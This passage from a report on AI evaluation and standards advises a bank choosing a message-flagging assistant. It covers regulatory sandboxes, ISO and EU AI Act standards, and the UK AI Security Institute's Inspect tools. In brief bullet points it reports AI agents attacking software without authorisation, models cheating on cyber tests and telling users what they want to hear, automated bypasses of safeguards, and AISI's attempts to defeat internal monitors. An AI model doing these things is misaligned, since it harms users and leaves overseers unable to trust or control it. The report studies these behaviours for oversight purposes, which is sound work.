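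Draft British regulations would also let makers of medical software set out possible changes in advance, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The provisions cover only products that an approved body must examine, so they leave out the lowest-risk class.

The AI Airlock tested such plans before the draft appeared. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. The most relevant to the bank is NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise the records of patients leaving hospital. Its change plan covers edits to the prompts (the instructions given to the model), new reference data, a different underlying model and changes to the monitoring. Each kind of change has its own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off.

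The team monitors measures such as how often the software invents facts and how much it leaves out. Under the plan, a proposed change can go ahead only if it meets thresholds on those measures. The team found that automatic grading by another language model was not enough on its own, and that clinicians had to help calibrate the measures. The bank could write a similar plan for its assistant without waiting for a regulator, using recall and the number of flags as the measures.

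Deciding which changes are big enough to need a regulator's attention proved difficult. Panakeia, which makes software that analyses images of bowel cancer tissue, compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its product. The newer version performed better and had the same purpose and risk class, but existing guidance did not make clear whether the company could treat the update as minor. DeepX, which makes software for sorting skin lesions, raised the possibility that risk may rise if clinicians stop confirming the software's results, even if the model hasn't changed. The bank would face the same question if it replaced its staff's checks with automatic letters.

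The programme also showed the risk of testing changes only in the laboratory. Tortus, which makes the note-drafting software, added a control to stop people from manipulating the model into acting outside its purpose. The control worked in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the model. The MHRA report also says that about 39% of real notes contained output outside the product's purpose without active guardrails, and 20% with them. It does not reconcile these two findings.

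Tortus collected its real-world results in a "shadow run", which tests software on live cases alongside normal work. The bank could do the same with a new model for a week or two before switching. At the error rates above, the two versions would disagree on about 430 messages a day, and staff could read a sample of those.

The Airlock's results deserve some caution. The MHRA advised on the methods, but its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the developers carried out all the tests and analysis of their own products.

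### Live testing in finance

The closest financial equivalent is the FCA's AI Live Testing. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, explains that firms try out AI services in real-world conditions with support from the regulator and from Advai, a company that tests AI. The first group started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more firms, among them Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Their uses range from explaining credit scores to detecting money laundering (FCA, 2026), and they are also exploring how to monitor AI once it is in use.

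The programme has no overall evaluation yet. The FCA (2025) committed to publishing one and now expects to do so in the first quarter of 2027. Some lessons from the programme went into *AI in financial services* (2026), the collection of good and poor practice that firms had been waiting for, which the FCA published on 19 October. According to a law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the collection concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and operational resilience, and firms should expect closer supervision of their AI. The bank's assistant exists to find vulnerable customers, so supervisors could reasonably ask the bank for its results before and after each update.

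## What published standards and certificates show

A supplier that won't share its test results may offer the bank a certificate instead. The certificate's value depends on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, while ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the companies that audit organisations against 42001. Other standards describe how to test AI on particular kinds of task, such as sorting items into categories.

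The bank lacks a standard that states how good a result has to be, even though many standards on AI have been published. By July 2026 the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The European committee had published 18 and was working on 35.

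### What a 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security. An organisation using it decides which of its activities the management system covers, writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and the effects on people, assigns responsibilities, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. One control requires it to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and the criteria it uses.

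A bank that wants a certificate would go through these steps, which are much the same for all ISO management systems:

1. The bank and the certification body agree on the scope, which might be the whole bank or only its customer service department.
2. In the stage 1 audit, auditors read the bank's policies and risk assessments and decide whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. In the stage 2 audit, they interview staff, examine records and follow a sample of AI systems from approval into everyday use.
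4. They record any failure to meet the standard as a major or minor nonconformity. The bank must correct major ones before it can get the certificate, and needs an acceptable plan for minor ones.
5. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter check, and the bank needs a full recertification every three years.

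Suppose the bank uses system B, which is 95% accurate but misses 45 of 100 struggling customers. The bank's test plan required at least 90% accuracy. The auditor asks for the plan, the test result, the manager's approval and the monitoring records. The bank provides them all, and they are consistent. The bank has done what 42001 requires and can get its certificate. A good auditor might suggest that recall would be a better measure, but the bank could ignore the suggestion because the standard lets it choose its own criteria.

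If the bank's plan had required 80% recall and the bank had launched system B anyway, the auditor could have recorded a nonconformity because the bank had broken its own rule. This is useful because a team under pressure to launch may be tempted to lower a pass mark quietly, and an outsider who compares the plan with the result can catch it. But this kind of audit can't hold the bank to a stricter standard than the one it wrote for itself.

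Sampling and timing limit the certificate further. A bank with 60 AI systems might have an auditor look closely at six, and the assistant may not be among them. If the supplier's update that lowered recall from 85% to 70% arrived the day after an audit, the assistant would miss about 11,000 more messages from struggling customers before the auditors returned a year later. The bank has to find that fault through its own monitoring. The auditors check only that the bank has monitoring and acts on it.

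A supplier's certificate is less directly connected to the bank's customers than the bank's own certificate is. It covers the supplier's management, perhaps at only one office or for one product line, but not the bank's instructions to the model or the backlog in the bank's support team. The bank should therefore read the scope printed on the certificate before giving it any weight.

The bank should also check who issued the certificate. A company can sell 42001 certificates without accreditation, so the bank should look for the mark of an accreditation body such as UKAS. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what auditors must know about the technology. A certifier that meets these requirements is more likely to notice a weak test plan, but it still has no pass mark to apply.

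The number of firms using 42001 is hard to establish. *British Standards Institute*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a BSI survey in which around a quarter of organisations were taking steps to align with the standard, and only a few were confident that they could audit their own AI systems. BSI sells training and certification for 42001, so it benefits from finding firms unprepared. Saying that a firm aligns with a standard is also a weaker claim than saying it holds a certificate.

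### Standards for test methods

The standards closest to the assistant's job get less attention. The assistant sorts messages into two groups, and ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of classification systems. It gives testers common definitions of measures such as precision and recall. Portail Qualité lists a broader replacement, ISO/IEC 4213, as still under development. It gives the same status for ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems, and ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Standards on the robustness of neural networks and on reducing bias in classification are already available.

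A method standard could remove some of the confusion behind Gemma-4's two scores, which were 41 points apart. But it can define the formula for recall without settling whether a customer who writes "things are a bit tight" should be counted.

A laboratory needs both a test method and a limit, as it has for a kettle, before it can issue a certificate. Someone has to write a certification scheme that combines the two. ISO/IEC 42007, another draft on the Luxembourg list, is meant to guide people who design such schemes for AI systems.

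### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act bases its rules on the product rather than the organisation. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. A British bank comes under the Act if it puts such a system on the EU market or uses the system's output there. An assistant that only offers customers help is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the lending team used its flags to decide who gets a loan.

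Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. That is close to what this bank wants to know, but the Act gives no figures. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with measurement institutes and others. The article sets no deadline for this and does not require anyone to use the results.

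A short paragraph in Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used to assess it, in the instructions for use. This may be the most useful part of the article for a buyer, because it gives them a figure to check. But the provider initially chooses the measure, and a provider of system B would be tempted to declare 95% accuracy and leave out recall.

Article 40 gives providers that follow a harmonised standard a "presumption of conformity". Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must demonstrate compliance itself. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement, and the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats this limit. A provider that follows a standard on quality management therefore gets no presumption that its system is accurate.

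Independent checks are also rarer than the term "high-risk" suggests. Of the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. A company that sells credit-scoring software will assess its own product and sign a declaration. A lender that buys the software will get that declaration, backed by a legal duty and possible fines, but usually no third-party certificate.

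### How a European standard is made

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC are responsible for planning the harmonised standards. They gave the work on AI to a joint technical committee, JTC 21. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. National standards bodies send the experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, public agencies and interest groups. Organisations that represent trade unions, consumers and small firms also take part, but they can't vote as national bodies do. Luxembourg's national committee on AI alone has 28 delegates.

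artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, a guide to the process, describes the sequence. The Commission requests a standard, and the committee's working groups write a draft. National bodies then put the draft out for public comment and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry. The committee deals with the comments, the national bodies vote again, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. Finally, the Commission checks the text against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. For some other laws the Commission hires consultants to help with that check, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself.

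Until the Commission cites it, a published standard gives a supplier no presumption of conformity, however closely the supplier follows it.

BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, and members must adopt European standards unchanged as national standards. A British bank will therefore be able to buy a British edition of each AI Act standard and ask suppliers to follow it. But the standard will carry no presumption of conformity in Britain, because the Act isn't British law.

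International standards such as 42001 go through a similar series of drafts and ballots, with one vote for each participating country. ISO estimates that this takes about three years from proposal to publication.

### One standard finished, and the rest in progress

JTC 21 has finished one of the standards that the Commission wanted for high-risk systems. EN 18286, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and corresponds to Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle in any sector. Its path shows where the time went:

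| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI | May 2023 |
| The draft enters enquiry | 30 October 2025 |
| The approval vote closes | 11 June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The enquiry and vote dates come from two CEN-CENELEC catalogue entries, *prEN 18286* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Drafting took about 29 months, and everything after that, including the Commission's check, took less than a year.

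Banks have less use for EN 18286 than other firms. Under Article 17, a bank that builds its own high-risk system meets most of the quality management duty by complying with the EU's existing rules on bank governance. The standard matters more to the software companies that supply banks.

Two other CEN-CENELEC standards, *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation), went out for enquiry in May 2026. The German enquiry on the risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The committee's programme also includes drafts on bias, data quality, transparency and human oversight.

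Accuracy and robustness, the parts of Article 15 that matter most to the bank, are the furthest behind. Each now has its own part in a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the German project on accuracy and shows no draft. DIN gives the same date for robustness. The committee was considering both subjects before then. The Commission's original request covered them, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* called for specialists to join the work when the framework was still planned as a single standard. More than three years after the request, buyers still have no public draft on either subject.

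### Why the work ran late

The Commission first requested the standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025 in a revised request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that JTC 21 missed both dates.

Part of the trouble was that the committee began work before the Act became law. The European Commission based its May 2023 request on the proposal for the Act, according to *Standardisation request AI Act*, the request that later replaced it. The final Act appeared in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline.

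The committee couldn't adopt international standards as they stood either. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), called for standards that address risks to people's health, safety and rights and apply to AI systems as products. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about an organisation and its own objectives.

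The experts were also overworked. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports that in March 2025 JTC 21 produced a health and safety paper on managing the stress of heavy workloads and a guide to running meetings with large numbers of experts. Most experts do this work alongside another job.

The original timetable now looks unrealistic. A European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had given JTC 21 less than two years to produce a set of standards on a new subject. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation, which is faster than average.

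In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a draft to skip the second vote if its enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The small group was the more promising measure because drafting had taken most of the time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the work had accelerated significantly by February 2026.

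Most of the standards in the set still look likely to miss the target. The catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. Standards can come out earlier than listed, though. The catalogue once listed January 2027 for EN 18286, which was published six months before that.

### The dates that now apply

Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. In its preamble, the European Parliament and the Council gave the delayed standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

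The rules for stand-alone high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists recruitment, education and access to essential services among these uses, which also include credit scoring. For AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Article 15 may therefore not apply to a new AI device a hospital buys until the second half of 2028.

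Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The preamble doesn't explain how large a change has to be to count as significant, so a supplier that replaces the language model inside its product will have to judge whether that change qualifies. A buyer in 2028 should ask whether the supplier is relying on this exemption, because similar products on sale that year could be subject to quite different requirements.

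The accuracy standard may still not be ready by the new dates. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. Skipping the second vote would save some weeks, and the Commission might check the text faster. If the standard is late, providers of credit-scoring systems will have a legal duty to make their systems accurate before they have a harmonised standard for showing that they are.

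Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, and these give the same presumption of conformity. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for when it can use this power, and wider use of interim documents while a standard is unfinished. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested standards by October for the general-purpose models that many of these systems are built on. Providers of those models can follow a code of practice, but that gives them no presumption of conformity.

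### Who writes the standards, and who can see

Critics have long complained that companies write the rules they must later follow. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that just over half of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Their large share is unsurprising because these firms know how the systems work and can afford to lend staff for years of meetings, but it gives them more chances than a debt charity would get to argue that a requirement is impractical.

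Outsiders can't easily find out whether those arguments succeed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint about the affiliations of experts and the secrecy of minutes. The Commission had told the complainant that members of JTC 21 share the minutes and participant lists among themselves, but that the minutes could not be made public "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". Stieffatre reported in *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* that standards bodies also have no obligation to publish minutes of their meetings with the Commission.

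The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026 and supplied documents for inspection. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that these clarified how the Commission monitors the development of AI standards and what it does to include different interests, but considered that important transparency issues remained. On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure that the process becomes more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

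CEN and CENELEC reply that they are committed to inclusive standards, and some evidence supports this. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, with chairs from the trade union confederation and ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work. ANEC's experts helped with EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for stronger consumer protection, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Every draft also goes out for public comment.

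This shows that consumer groups were represented, which has some value, but not how often the committee accepted their arguments. Publishing how the committee dealt with each major comment would show their influence better than counting members. The October 2025 measures make this more urgent, because a small group of experts can draft faster than a large committee but represents fewer interests. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society, also calls for more funding for groups that can't afford to take part.

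Cost is another barrier. DIN charges from €173.40 for the draft on risk management alone. A large bank can easily afford that, but a charity that advises people in debt might want to read ten such documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. The argument seems at least as strong for a standard used to help decide whether a credit-scoring system is lawful.

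### Process in place of performance

For a buyer, the more serious complaint is that the finished standards describe how a supplier should work, not how good the result must be. CEN-CENELEC writes of EN 18286 that "this standard changes everything". It may greatly change a supplier's paperwork, but a supplier could have a complete quality management system, with a test plan, records and a complaints procedure, and still sell system B.

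The standards bodies have a reasonable answer to this. EN 18286 is part of a set, and other standards in it, including those on accuracy and robustness, are meant to deal with the system itself. People can also verify documented processes, which CEN-CENELEC counts in the standard's favour. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for technical standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance. A committee that needs years to agree on a text would also be unwise to put a benchmark score in it. The dated GPT-5 models last about 16 months, and a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones when drafting starts could be saturated before the vote.

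However, the accuracy standard probably won't fill the whole gap. Its planned scope is "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", and it is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that has to cover recruitment software, exam marking and credit scoring can require a provider to choose a suitable measure, justify it and report the uncertainty, but it can hardly state what share of struggling customers a bank's assistant must find.

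Committees could still set reporting requirements for particular tasks without fixing a pass mark. JTC 21 is drafting a standard on evaluation methods for computer vision, and ISO/IEC 23282 should do something similar for language. If such a standard required every supplier of a classifier to report recall, precision and the margin of error on a described set of cases, it would work much like the FDA's rules for eye-screening software. The supplier of System B would then have to report its 55% recall, and a bank could reject the system without testing it.

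Until then, the bank can use standards to narrow its choice of suppliers and to see which questions it still has to ask. The table is current as of early December 2026. For drafts, the second column describes what the finished standard is meant to cover.

| Document | What following it can show | What it leaves unproved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation manages its AI through a documented system, within the scope on the certificate | How well any particular system performs | Published in 2023, with accredited certification available |
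| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier is fit to audit organisations against 42001 | Whether the audited organisation's AI works | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | The tester measured a classifier with standard definitions | Whether the test cases resemble the buyer's, and whether the score is high enough | Published in 2022, with a broader replacement in draft |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | The tester used common methods to evaluate a language system | Whether the result is good enough for the buyer's use | In draft in July 2026 |
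| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management meets Article 17 of the AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and every other requirement on the system itself | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | The provider identifies and manages risks to people | How many errors the system makes | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | The system keeps suitable records of its operation | Whether the recorded answers are right | In enquiry from May 2026 |
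| prEN 18282 | The system has suitable protection against attack | How it performs when nobody is attacking it | In enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | The provider has dealt with accuracy and robustness in an agreed way | Probably whether the level reached suits the buyer's customers | German projects opened in August 2026, with no public draft |

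## What the AI Security Institute tests and publishes

The bank cannot learn from any finished standard how many struggling customers its assistant misses, and AISI's tests are unlikely to measure this either. AISI tests AI models directly, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its website. But it spends most of its effort on severe risks, such as AI that helps someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Its free testing software is probably its most useful product for the bank.

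### Which models, and which risks

AISI concentrates on the most capable models. In October 2024 it explained that in its first year it had chosen systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament from Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI. This focus makes sense for a body that looks for new dangers, but a bank sorting 10,000 messages a day will often prefer a small, cheap model, which AISI may never have tested.

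AISI is just as selective about risks. After its change of name it refined its mission to focus on the most serious ones, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association. AISI's posts from 2026 give an idea of the work:

- In cybersecurity, it sets models puzzles in which they must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It also runs longer attacks on mock computer networks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the longer attacks from start to finish.
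- In biology, it tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes openly available protein models safer. The method worked, but its effect might not survive further training.
- It checks whether AI agents do things that nobody authorised. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software that other organisations rely on more often than earlier OpenAI models did.
- It attacks models' safeguards, and in February it published an automated way of getting past even the strongest ones.
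- It studies how AI affects people. One paper found that the phrasing of a user's message changes how readily a model tells the user what they want to hear.

The break-in puzzles are easier to score than the bank's test, because a model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, whereas two reviewers can disagree about whether a customer is in difficulty. But a model may find the text by cheating. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, so its testers can't rely on the final answer alone.

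No post listed on AISI's blog by 26 October is about how accurately a model sorts a bank's messages or summarises a patient's record.

### What companies let AISI see

AISI gets access by agreement, and some of that access is well beyond what customers can buy. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. By July 2026, it was also trying to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

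AISI describes itself as an independent technical partner to these companies. It tells them about weaknesses and suggests remedies. The opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. The bank benefits whenever a supplier fixes one, but may never learn that it existed.

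AISI shows the public less than it shows the companies. Its main public overview, the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, combines results from more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The charts show the best result so far at each date. AISI found, for example, that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A board can use these results to see how fast the technology is moving, but not to choose between two models.

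These findings also go out of date quickly. The report described models as still struggling with realistic multi-step cyberattacks, but by the following spring, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks.

The British government uses the results in its dealings with AI companies, national security bodies and other countries, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. None of those uses requires a pass mark, so a supplier can truthfully say that AISI has tested its model even if the model did badly. If a supplier's brochure makes this claim, the bank should ask what AISI tested and what it found.

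### A test in Inspect, step by step

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024. Anyone can use it free of charge, and it works with models from many suppliers. A test in Inspect has four main parts:

1. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input and a target answer. The bank would enter its 1,000 messages and the label its reviewers gave each one, "difficulty" or "no difficulty".
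2. The solver controls how the model gets from the input to a reply. The simplest solver just sends the message to the model. Others add instructions, let the model use tools or continue for several turns. The bank would use the same instructions here that it plans to use with customers.
3. The scorer compares the reply with the target. It can apply a simple rule, such as an exact match, or ask another language model to grade a written answer.
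4. The log records the model's name, the settings the tester chose, the messages sent and received, and the score for each sample.

The bank can compare two versions of a model by changing the model's name and keeping the rest of the test the same. It can also set Inspect to repeat each message several times, which shows how often answers change between runs.

The bank could still choose an unsuitable scorer. Inspect includes a ready-made one that marks any reply containing the target text as correct. If a customer is in difficulty and the target is "difficulty", the scorer marks the reply "no difficulty" as correct because it contains the target word. It still marks false alarms as errors, because when the target is "no difficulty", the reply "difficulty" doesn't contain the full phrase.

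Here is what that would do to the two systems from the bank's earlier test:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, exact match | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, target anywhere in the reply | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Recall, exact match | 85% | 55% |
| Recall, target anywhere in the reply | 100% | 100% |

With the wrong scorer, both systems seem to find every struggling customer, and B looks better because it raises fewer false alarms. The bank would therefore buy B, which misses three times as many people. A reader would spot the mistake in a few dozen of the logged replies but could not detect it from the final score alone.

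The best argument for shared software is that nearly all the published results Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. A supplier that hands over its Inspect test and log gives the bank most of what it needs to look for errors and rerun the test. AISI has also published dozens of ready-made tests under the name Inspect Evals, so two suppliers can run the same test without each writing its own version.

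Even with Inspect, the bank has to decide which customers count as being in difficulty, how much the model may write and what score is good enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, and suggest that it could become the industry's standard tool. It would then be standard in the sense of being widely used, like a popular spreadsheet program, rather than a technical standard.

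AISI released an Engineering Playbook in June 2026 for organisations that want more than Inspect. It describes the five layers of AISI's testing platform and links to the code that AISI has made public. It is meant for everyone from a single researcher running a first test to an organisation starting from nothing, and users can take one component without the rest. A bank with one message-flagging assistant probably needs only Inspect, but a bank with 60 AI systems might save a good deal of work by copying more of the design.

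### Three joint tests

The institutes in the International Network have run three joint exercises, partly to learn how to test the same thing in the same way.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Two models that anyone can download | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering five areas such as privacy and violent crime |
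| Published July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models, working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

Experts from the US, the UK and Singapore carried out the first exercise. A US government fact sheet on the Network's launch reported that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model, could affect the results. These institutes were working together and wanted their methods to match, so the methods of two suppliers working separately, each hoping for a high score, will probably differ more.

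Singapore led the second exercise, in which both people and AI graders judged the models' replies. The models' safeguards and the AI graders both worked better in some languages than in others. The participants also found that translations needed adjusting for local culture. A bank whose customers write in Welsh, Polish or Urdu should therefore measure recall separately in each language, and should not assume that a grader checked in English works in the others.

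In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated more on problems with the tests than on the models' scores, because methods for testing agents were still new. A test for leaks could, for example, give the same score to an agent that never managed to open a file of customer data and an agent that opened it and kept the contents private, although only the second has shown that it can be trusted with the data.

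### What the Network could not settle

In December 2025, about a year after its launch, the Network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to its present one. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes this as a change of focus towards the science behind evaluation. The ten members can still run their own tests. As coordinator for 2026, the UK leads the work of turning their discussions into detailed guidance, including the guide for independent testers that the Network finished in July.

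The new focus is promising for regulated firms, since better measurement would help someone testing a message sorter as much as someone testing for dangerous knowledge. But when members met researchers and companies in San Diego in late 2025, they could not settle several questions:

- whether each test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what testers should do first when money, staff and time are short
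- how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a template for test reports should be
- how to test whole AI systems and not just models.

The last of these matters most to a bank or hospital, whose systems can fail even when the model works. Members agreed that testers should evaluate systems, but the field was "yet to settle on best practice" for doing so.

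AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had published their own answers by the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore's institute addressed the question about systems, recommending that testers identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and assemble representative data. It says they should then choose measures that cover both the outcome and how the system reached it, and combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judgement.

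For the bank, a realistic environment would include the software that receives messages and the queue that staff work through. The outcome would be a phone call to a struggling customer, and one measure of how the system reached it would be how long the message waited. This proposal is closer to the bank's problem than most of what AISI publishes, but it comes from one institute and the ten members have not agreed to it.

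The French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask which results would change someone's decision, and to start with a light test. The bank could try a new model on 100 messages from struggling customers before it labels any more. The keyword search finds 60 of them, so the bank can drop the model if it finds only 40. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible while holding back sensitive test data. The bank would have to withhold its test messages anyway, because they contain customers' private information.

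The Network next plans to work on agreed practices for testing agents. In October 2026, the UK and Canada also renewed their own partnership, which covers evaluation methods and technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two governments will explore coordinated tests but have not committed to any particular one.

### Advice for developers, and a promise to the G20

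On 12 October 2026 the British government gave AISI a more public role in standards. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said AISI would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards. The same day AISI published its initial view of where it wants to see progress.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI argues that AI has improved faster than several of the practices that companies building the most advanced models use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It is particularly concerned that risks now appear during development, before a model is released. The paper sets out the technical practices and controls AISI considers most urgent. AISI wants to work with companies and other partners to develop these into best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

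AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it has no power to do so. Starting with practice seems sensible, because a committee would struggle to standardise methods that nobody has tried. But the approach relies on companies adopting the methods voluntarily, and a formal standard could take years. The bank would benefit indirectly if its supplier kept better control of models in development, though it would still have to measure its own assistant's recall.

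The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that AISI would publish details of "new international standards for discussion" before the G20 meets in Miami in December (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI does not appear to have published them by 5 December.

Burnham wants countries to agree on four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it. The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to turn these aims into an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

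The words "for discussion" suggest a proposal that is still far from a standard a certifier could use. Its reception is also hard to predict. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the US would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Countries could agree on technical standards without a new body, so the British plan may still be adopted, but it would then depend on existing organisations to check compliance.

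AISI told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A standard written now could require developers to use the best available methods and disclose what they find, but it could not guarantee that a model which meets it is safe.

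### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's dependence on goodwill became obvious in late September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) also reports that US agencies were to go before AISI.

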